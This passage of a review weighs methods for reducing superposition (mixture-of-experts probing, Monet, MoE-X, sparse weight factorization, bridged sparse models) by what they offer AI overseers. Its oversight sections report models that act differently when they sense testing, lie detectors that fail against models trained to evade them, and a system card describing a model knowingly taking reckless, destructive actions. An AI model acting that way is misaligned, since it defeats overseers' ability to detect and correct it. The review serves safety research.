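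Probes on experts often scored close to the maximum F1 of 1 with a single neuron, and using up to 64 neurons added little. Probes on dense models scored lower with one neuron and partly caught up as they used more. Among models with similar numbers of active parameters (those used on each token), the MoE models did better than the dense ones on nearly every concept.

MoE models have more parameters in total, but this probably doesn't explain their advantage. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion on each token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its 7 billion.

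Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. The differences were small, since every group of MoE models averaged roughly 0.9 or more even with one neuron. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend towards using more experts and activating a smaller share of them is making models more monosemantic.

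### Could the test favour experts?

Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of examples with and without each concept, but testing each expert only on the tokens sent to it can upset this balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present has an F1 of 0.95 without using the neurons. On balanced data, the same probe scores 0.67. Unless the researchers restored the balance after filtering, a high score could partly reflect how the router assigns tokens. Extra neurons would then improve the score little, a pattern the researchers interpret as monosemanticity.

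Reporting only the best result for each concept also favours MoE models, because OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-1B has 16 layers. If all the scores came from the same bell curve, the best of 16 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Real F1 scores don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only illustrative.

The number of attempts increases with routing sparsity:

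| Model | Share of experts active | Experts per layer | Layers | Experts to choose from, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 8 | 32 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 32 | 24 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | 66 | 28 | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | 65 | 47 | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 128 | 48 | 6,144 |

Selection could therefore produce the reported trend even if sparser routing had no effect on neurons. Counting neurons instead of experts weakens this objection. Mixtral has about 3.7 million MLP neurons, more than three times as many as OLMoE, yet it is in the lowest-scoring group.

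Some of the study's controls help. The researchers scored every probe on examples they hadn't used to train it, which guards against overfitting by a single probe but not against picking, from thousands, one that scored well by chance. They also chose the best layer for the dense models, which makes the comparison fairer, but the dense models still had far fewer candidates. For each concept, they counted how many experts came within 95% of the best score. This count can show whether a result depends on one expert that scored well by chance, but the same filter could raise the scores of many experts. The comparison with OLMo-7B rules out total size as the explanation, but not filtering or selection.

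A more direct control would divide each dense layer into 64 random groups of neurons, test each group on a similarly filtered set of tokens and report the best score. If the dense model then scored nearly as well as OLMoE, routing would account for little of OLMoE's score.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the written moves of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. They took the F1 score of the neuron that best predicted each property of the board, then averaged these scores to get a measure called coverage. A neuron counted as zero whenever its expert didn't run, so the test also included tokens that the router had sent to other experts. Coverage was 0.356 for a dense model and 0.424 for an ordinary MoE model with the same number of active parameters.

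This suggests that filtering doesn't explain the whole advantage of MoE models. Selection could still explain it, because the MoE layer had 16,384 neurons to choose from and the dense layer had 4,096. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached 0.53, higher than either of these scores. Greater width may therefore account for much of the improvement, with routing mainly reducing the computation that width requires.

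### Do whole experts have one role?

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts. One expert in OLMoE's last layer seemed to close LaTeX brackets, and another handled the endings of chemical names. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8 in a detection test. The researchers then wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80% of the time.

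These results support the descriptions of what experts do most strongly, but they don't show that an expert does only one thing. OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 of the 2 million in the sample. The researchers used only the 40 passages where each expert acted most strongly, and even these could be mixed. One expert seemed to complete abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 examples were "i.e.", but it also helped to complete "jungle", "Nissen" and computer file paths.

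Ye and colleagues argue that individual experts remain polysemantic, citing earlier studies that found only weak links between experts and recognisable categories. They recommend looking at paths, the sequences of top-scoring experts that tokens pass through. In nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path often had related meanings, even in different languages. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words with the same meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed different paths depending on whether it introduced something, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

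Paths are much more specific than single experts. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, and the analysis covered about 10 million tokens. The router tends to give similar activations similar scores, so a long path could group related tokens even if none of its experts had a clear role. The finding doesn't contradict the probing results, because a polysemantic expert can contain monosemantic neurons.

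### Monet's shared parts

If experts do too many things because they are too large, smaller ones might help. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed a model with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separately would need a lot of memory. For PEER, an earlier design with one neuron per expert, Park and colleagues calculate that a million experts in every layer would add 103 billion parameters to a model that uses 1.3 billion at a time.

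Monet avoids this by building experts from shared parts. One version has 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves per layer, and any lower half can pair with any upper half, which gives 512² experts:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the lower half, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to the upper half, and σ is the nonlinear function. A second version divides each expert into left and right halves instead.

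Monet's layers are narrower than its number of experts suggests. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the lower half of each expert contains 16 neurons, and a layer has 8,192 neurons in total, the usual four per dimension of the residual stream. Each lower half is shared by 512 experts, so an expert could have a clear role even if its neurons were polysemantic.

Park and colleagues tested the experts by removing them. In a version trained on code, removing the roughly 57,000 experts that favoured Python lowered its score on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points, and its scores on five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts most closely associated with toxic text reduced the chance that the model would continue a toxic prompt with toxic text from 93% to 77%, with no change in average performance on other tasks. These tests show that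 routing separates some kinds of knowledge well enough to remove them. The paper gives examples of experts with clear meanings, such as US states, but no interpretability score.

Monet performed slightly worse than a dense model. At about 4 billion parameters, its better version averaged 51.1% on eight question sets, compared with 52.0% for the dense model. Monet doesn't save computation, because it runs all the expert halves on every token and combines them using the router's scores. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needed about 9% more parameters and 8% more computation than its dense counterpart.

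*A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* reports further work that builds on PEER and Monet, and describes it as a bet that could fail.

### Sending tokens to the quietest experts

Yang and colleagues kept ordinary, separate experts but changed how they activate and how the router chooses them. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside each expert, which sets many neurons to exactly zero. The router then favours the experts that should have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from the averages and variances of each expert's weights:

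expected active neurons = D · Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, and μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs before the ReLU. Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed value is positive. In tests, the resulting scores closely tracked the actual sparsity of each expert's activations.

The table compares the designs on chess, with the same number of active parameters in every model. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from the neurons' activity.

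| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 design | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, lower and upper halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Both versions of Monet scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because experts built from shared parts can't be selected independently. The same could apply to PEER, which also scores its experts in pairs of lists. Monet's designers reported no such score, so this is the best available test of its neurons, though it used only one small chess model.

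MoE-X's coverage was almost the same as an ordinary MoE model's, so its special features helped mainly with reconstruction. Most of that gain came from the ReLU activation function, which alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. Adding the new router raised it to 0.840. ReLU also cut the number of active neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166. MoE-X had an advantage in training because it started from the weights of a trained dense model.

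On ordinary text, automated descriptions of MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as those of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and descriptions of a larger version's neurons were more accurate. The test included weak activations, so it is more convincing than one based only on the strongest examples. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 and 18.4 for an ordinary MoE model. But the small MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million, so the comparison doesn't show that MoE-X is better for the same amount of computation.

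### The price in memory

An MoE model saves computation but has to store every expert. Judging by the size of one expert, the small MoE-X has about 516 million parameters in total, roughly four times as many as GPT-2. At two bytes per parameter, OLMoE's 6.9 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, while a dense model with as many parameters as OLMoE uses per token would take up about 2.6. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures are about 60 and 6 gigabytes.

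Leaving idle experts out of fast memory has limited benefit because different tokens need different experts. If OLMoE's router selected experts evenly and independently for each token, a layer would use about 93% of its experts within 20 tokens.

The extra memory does improve performance somewhat. Park and colleagues report that, among models trained on 100 billion tokens, OLMoE averaged 50.2% on their eight question sets, between dense models with 1.3 billion parameters (48.4%) and 3.8 billion (52.0%). The comparison is rough because the models didn't all train on the same text, but it suggests that OLMoE used computation more efficiently than a dense model of the same active size, and memory less efficiently than a dense model about half its total size.

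## What overseers would gain, compared with reading ordinary models

Reducing superposition usually increases a model's loss, memory use or computation. This is worthwhile only if it gives the people who oversee AI systems important information that they couldn't get more easily from an ordinary model. Those people include developers' own safety teams, outside evaluators and regulators.

### What overseers want to know

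Behavioural tests show what a model did, but often not why. A summer 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog discusses models that go along with harmful requests. Overseers want to know whether such a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead anyway. The transcripts might look the same in both cases, but knowingly causing harm is a much worse sign.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The post's main examples come from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, but the researchers say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

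By examining a model's activations and weights, overseers could find dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, or deceptive reasoning that never appears in the model's text. When they find the mechanism behind a behaviour, they also need to check that it is the whole mechanism, since the model might be able to produce the same behaviour another way. They could then use this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases need the strongest evidence because they have to cover situations nobody has tested.

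### How far current oversight rests on internal evidence

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also searches the activations for signs of unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppresses those signals to see whether the behaviour changes.

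The arguments about overall risk seem to depend much more on other evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of relevant capabilities such as keeping secrets. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 using Anthropic's documents, outside research and its own measurements of the model's capabilities. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than findings from models' activations, had made it less certain.

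Evidence from a model's internals already helps explain particular incidents, but it plays little part in arguments that a model is safe. Less superposition could give it a larger role if it made the evidence much more complete or reliable.

### Detecting a concept someone has in mind

Overseers who know what they are looking for can label examples and train a probe for one direction, without needing a list of all the model's features. Superposition still matters because interference from other features can set off the probe.

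A fairly small reduction in interference can make a detector for rare features far more useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 dimensions with 16 active features of strength 1, typical interference was about 0.13. If interference follows a bell curve, a detector that sounds an alarm whenever the reading exceeds 0.5 will give about 39 false alarms per million tokens. For a dangerous feature that occurs once in a million tokens, only about one alarm in 40 would be real. Doubling the number of dimensions, or halving the number of active features, would cut the false alarms to about one in 90 million tokens.

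However, many false alarms have nothing to do with superposition. Templeton and colleagues found autoencoder units for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. Even in a model with no superposition, a unit for deception might respond to a novel about a con artist, because the concept is present in the text.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Naseem's survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that lie detectors are reasonably accurate but struggle with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade them. Separating features more cleanly would not by itself solve either problem.

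### Finding the unexpected and ruling out other causes

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. To find an unexpected danger, overseers would have to examine a model's features or connections without choosing a behaviour first, and superposition hinders this much more than it hinders probing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights in this way, and it found reliable descriptions for far more of the non-zero weights in sparse models than in dense ones. Even in the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss most had reliable descriptions.

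Sparse connections also make it easier to check whether a mechanism is complete. In Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit, the main components have 32 connections that the circuit doesn't use, so a person could examine them all. In a dense model, each component has hundreds or thousands of connections, and many have small effects that might matter only on rare inputs.

A model without superposition could still have a backup mechanism, like the one that let Korznikov and colleagues' model predict "mirror" without its three-neuron circuit. Cleaner units might help someone trace that mechanism.

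Reducing superposition also does not make a complicated computation short. Gao and colleagues expect that, even on optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in capable models will involve extremely large and complicated circuits. They suggest having AI systems read these circuits, and suspect that such automated work is limited by a lack of simple units to describe. Sparse training could supply those units, but they accept that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

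### Autoencoders and transcoders

Fitting an autoencoder or transcoder to a trained model takes a separate training run, but it doesn't reduce the model's capabilities or increase the compute needed to run it.

Larger autoencoders bring diminishing returns. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. The share of units that never became active rose from 2% to 35% to 65%, leaving about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million working units. The largest autoencoder had 32 times as many units as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones.

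All three left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. This remainder may matter more to overseers than its size suggests, because autoencoders tend to miss rare features, which contribute little to the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces ordinary text well could still have no unit for a danger that appears once in a billion tokens.

Circuits made from these units can also be hard to read. Gao and colleagues say that one well-known method explains behaviour only with thousands of autoencoder units and hundreds of thousands of connections. Newer methods, based on transcoders that span several layers, have produced readable circuits for commercial models. But these methods don't fully explain where attention heads attend, and they produce a clean circuit only for one prompt at a time.

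The other weakness is reliability. Even the transcoder fell well short of recovering the true vectors in the test on the children's-story model. Researchers could test each unit further before trusting it, by changing its value and checking what the model does. This is practical for one suspicious unit but much less practical for millions.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Overseers might not always need an autoencoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons form circuits about as small as those made from autoencoder units. The team mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, on grammatical agreement. For example, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", sometimes with other nouns in between.

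Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. They used the outputs of MLP layers, which are entries in the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. The earlier work also used a noisier method to estimate which units mattered. Arora and colleagues score each neuron by

score = Δv · ∂m/∂v

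where Δv is the change in the neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions, and m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. To calculate the derivative, they replace the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that are valid for that input. They then test the chosen neurons in the original model.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect results. Freezing all the others at their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and freezing only these 200 removed nearly all of it. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters supported the same conclusions. The method needs no extra training, and because it uses the model's own neurons, it leaves no reconstruction error.

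This weakens the case for retraining, especially if the overseer already has a particular behaviour to explain. But it doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, because a polysemantic neuron could also play one clear part in choosing a verb and unrelated parts in other tasks. The connections between the neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the model's preference. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit has nine connections and took about a day to explain. At that rate, one person would need about 44 working years to explain 100,000 connections, although AI systems might do it much faster.

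A second experiment shows how much a reader might have to leave out. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals, as expected, and changing the activations of five of the six groups changed its top answer. In most of the 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These tests are convincing evidence of what the chosen neurons do, but the circuit also includes the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

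### Factorizing the weights after training

Sparse connections were the main attraction of weight-sparse training, and a method from August 2026 adds some of them to a finished model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. The unit reads from the inputs where its column of A is non-zero, and writes to the outputs where its row of B is non-zero. The method looks for the A and B that minimise

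E‖hW − hAB‖²

for a fixed number of non-zero entries, where h is an activation from a sample of ordinary text.

On one matrix from GPT-2 Small, the factorization came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, compared with about a million for a transcoder. Among replacements with almost equal loss, the factorization needed fewer connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on four tasks. It had the same advantage on a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B, a model more than 200 times as large as GPT-2 Small.

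The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with factorized versions. The combined errors initially gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The factorization used 20.6 million tokens in total, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, only the factorized model's circuits proved necessary for the behaviour.

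This is a strong argument against starting again for anyone who already has a dense model. But the comparison is weaker evidence against weight-sparse training than it looks. About 68% of the weights were zero in both models, while Gao and colleagues got their smallest circuits with up to 99.9% zeros. The data saving also doesn't count the text GPT-2 was originally trained on.

The units aren't very sparse either. A factorization of 12 GPT-2 matrices had 9,208 units, or about 767 per matrix. Each matrix has about 2.36 million weights, so if the factors have half that many non-zero entries, an average unit has roughly 1,500 connections. That is fewer than the 3,840 a unit would have in a dense factorization, but far more than units have in Gao and colleagues' circuits.

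Fitting the factors to ordinary text creates a problem for oversight. There aren't enough non-zero entries to copy W exactly, so the method puts most of the error into directions that ordinary text rarely uses, and a rare, dangerous behaviour might depend on those directions. Another version avoids this bias by minimising ‖W − AB‖², which requires no text. When the number of non-zero entries was cut by 75%, this version reproduced the weights more accurately than the text-fitted one (a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415), but the model's predictions on ordinary text were worse. An overseer might reasonably use both versions.

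Yan and colleagues don't claim that the method can certify a model as safe. The units it finds can change with the settings or the sample of text, and they may be polysemantic. The circuits may not cover rare, dangerous cases. The factorization also leaves the residual stream as crowded as before.

### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried training a weight-sparse model to follow an existing dense model, so that the sparse model could help interpret the dense one. They connected the two with bridges before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose units are the sparse model's channels.

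Training rewards accurate conversion between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also runs mixtures of the two, such as the first few layers of the dense model followed by a bridge and the remaining layers of the sparse model, and rewards predictions that match the dense model's. This encourages the two models to do similar things at the same depth, whereas models trained separately could reach the same answer in different ways.

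The researchers tested the idea on one four-layer dense model. For each of two tests, they bridged a different four-layer sparse model to it, found a circuit in the sparse model, chose a channel with an apparent meaning, and changed its value by some amount Δ. If dᵢ is the decoder direction for that channel, the dense model's activation changes from h to

h + Δdᵢ

In one test, the channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers used a prompt with a double-quoted string but set the channel to its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

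The other test used the Python lines "while True", which needs a colon, and "return True", which needs a new line. One channel was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "while", "if" or "except". Setting the channel to that value on a "return" line made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues say this is consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation.

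These tests show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a useful direction in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit, since directions from autoencoders can also steer a model. The bridge's conversion errors also again leave part of the dense model unexplained. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict a new mistake by the dense model, as the researchers did, without bridges, for long nested lists.

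Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text related to an important subject, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, and using the results in a safety case. Bridging a frontier model across everything it can do would take far too much compute, but a sparse model limited to one subject would have less to learn, so it could be smaller.

This seems more promising for refusal than for deception. Developers can collect many harmful requests and see whether the model refuses, but they may not know which situations would lead it to deceive. Deception could also draw on much of what a model knows about people and the world, so it may be a broader subject than it sounds. Any resulting evidence would apply only to situations similar to those in the training text.

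### The costs side by side

The table includes the main methods that researchers have tried on language models.

| Method | Largest test | Measured gain | Measured price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet | Units for deception and other abstract concepts | Separate training run; up to 35% of variance unexplained |
| Ordinary neurons | Gemma 2 9B | In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons control verb agreement | No training; about 100,000 connections preserve 80% of the effect |
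| Sparse Weight Decomposition | One matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, or 48 of GPT-2 Small | Fewer connections per circuit than a transcoder with equal loss | Under 1% of the transcoder's training data; an inexact copy |
| Softmax linear units | 50 billion parameters | Interpretable neurons rise from 35% to 60%, but from 33% to 42% in the largest model | About the same performance; weak activations may hide other features |
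| Eight active neurons per layer | Five layers, children's stories | Interpretation score of 0.866, against 0.605 at equal loss | 8 times the MLP neurons and about 4 times the MLP computation |
| Codebooks | 410 million parameters | Codes that can steer the topic | Loss rises from 2.41 to 2.74 |
| Sparse residual stream | 24 layers, web text | Some entries keep their meaning across layers | Perplexity rises from 9.33 to 11.63 at equal width |
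| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 16 times fewer connections per circuit at equal loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Mixture of experts | Tens of billions of parameters | Single neurons detect concepts better, though the test may favour experts | About 60 gigabytes instead of 6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Bridges | Four-layer models | One strong steering effect and one weaker one | Training a sparse model and bridges as well as the dense model |

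The gains can't be compared on a single scale, because nobody can convert an interpretation score into a circuit size. Even circuit sizes count different kinds of connections. In weight-sparse models, each connection is a single weight, while in Arora and colleagues' circuits, it is an estimated influence between neurons that may pass through many weights.

The losses for codebooks and sparse residual streams come from different text and different models, so they don't show which method reduces performance less. The data saving for Sparse Weight Decomposition applies only if a trained dense model already exists, while the figure for sparse weights covers training and running a complete model.

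Sparse weights and sparse activations allow the closest comparison, because both studies matched the loss of an ordinary model. For a whole standard transformer, eight active neurons per layer would take roughly 3 times as much computation as an ordinary model, compared with at least 100 times for sparse weights. This large gap would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but sparse activations leave the connections dense. The increase in computation for sparse activations could also be much larger on general text than on children's stories.

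### Is the price worth paying?

Gao and colleagues think the drawbacks of sparse models are acceptable for small models built for researchers to study. They would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. If sparse and dense models of all sizes learn some of the same mechanisms, researchers could use the small models to learn what to look for in frontier models. As early evidence, they found that sparse and dense models mostly have difficulty with the same tokens. This is weak support, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The bracket circuit is better evidence, because it revealed a mistake that dense models also make.

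Models built for study can be useful even if their mechanisms don't carry over to other models. Korznikov and colleagues built theirs to test interpretability tools against known answers, and released all 35 models with checkpoints from throughout training. If an autoencoder fails to find the neurons in a small model where everything favours it, overseers have good reason to distrust it elsewhere. Success would be weaker evidence, because a tool could work on a small model trained on children's stories and fail on a frontier model. A model of GPT-3's ability might also be too weak to show the kinds of deception that overseers worry about most.

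A more ambitious goal is to make frontier models themselves interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues argue that highly sparse models may not have to perform worse, because a moderate increase in width can make up for fewer active neurons. They note that mixture-of-experts models already expand their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. Schug's efficient sparse models make this more plausible, but nobody has shown that the neurons in the large versions are monosemantic.

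For weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues themselves say the cost rules this goal out. A training run that would cost $100 million for a dense model would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and every answer would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to produce. Even if better engineering cut the increase to tenfold, few developers would accept it if their competitors did not.

Yan and colleagues also cite an objection unrelated to computing costs. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large neural network may have no compact explanation that a person could understand. If so, removing superposition would produce an enormous number of clear parts without making the whole model understandable. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working from the top down, starting with broad patterns in a model's behaviour and representations.

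Part of the disagreement is about what interpretability is for. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic research, which tries to improve performance on particular safety tasks, from ambitious research, which seeks a complete account of how a model works. Pragmatic researchers have little reason to retrain a model if a probe on an ordinary one detects the same problems. Ambitious researchers see more value in training for less superposition, because every tool they can apply after ordinary training leaves part of the model unexplained, which is a serious defect for their purposes.

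The pragmatic case is easier to test. Researchers could train an ordinary model and a sparser one to be equally capable, give both the same hidden bad behaviour, and measure how often auditors with the same time and budget find it in each. The clearest results so far come from tasks such as closing strings and finishing children's stories, which provide little evidence about whether sparser models would make deception easier to catch.
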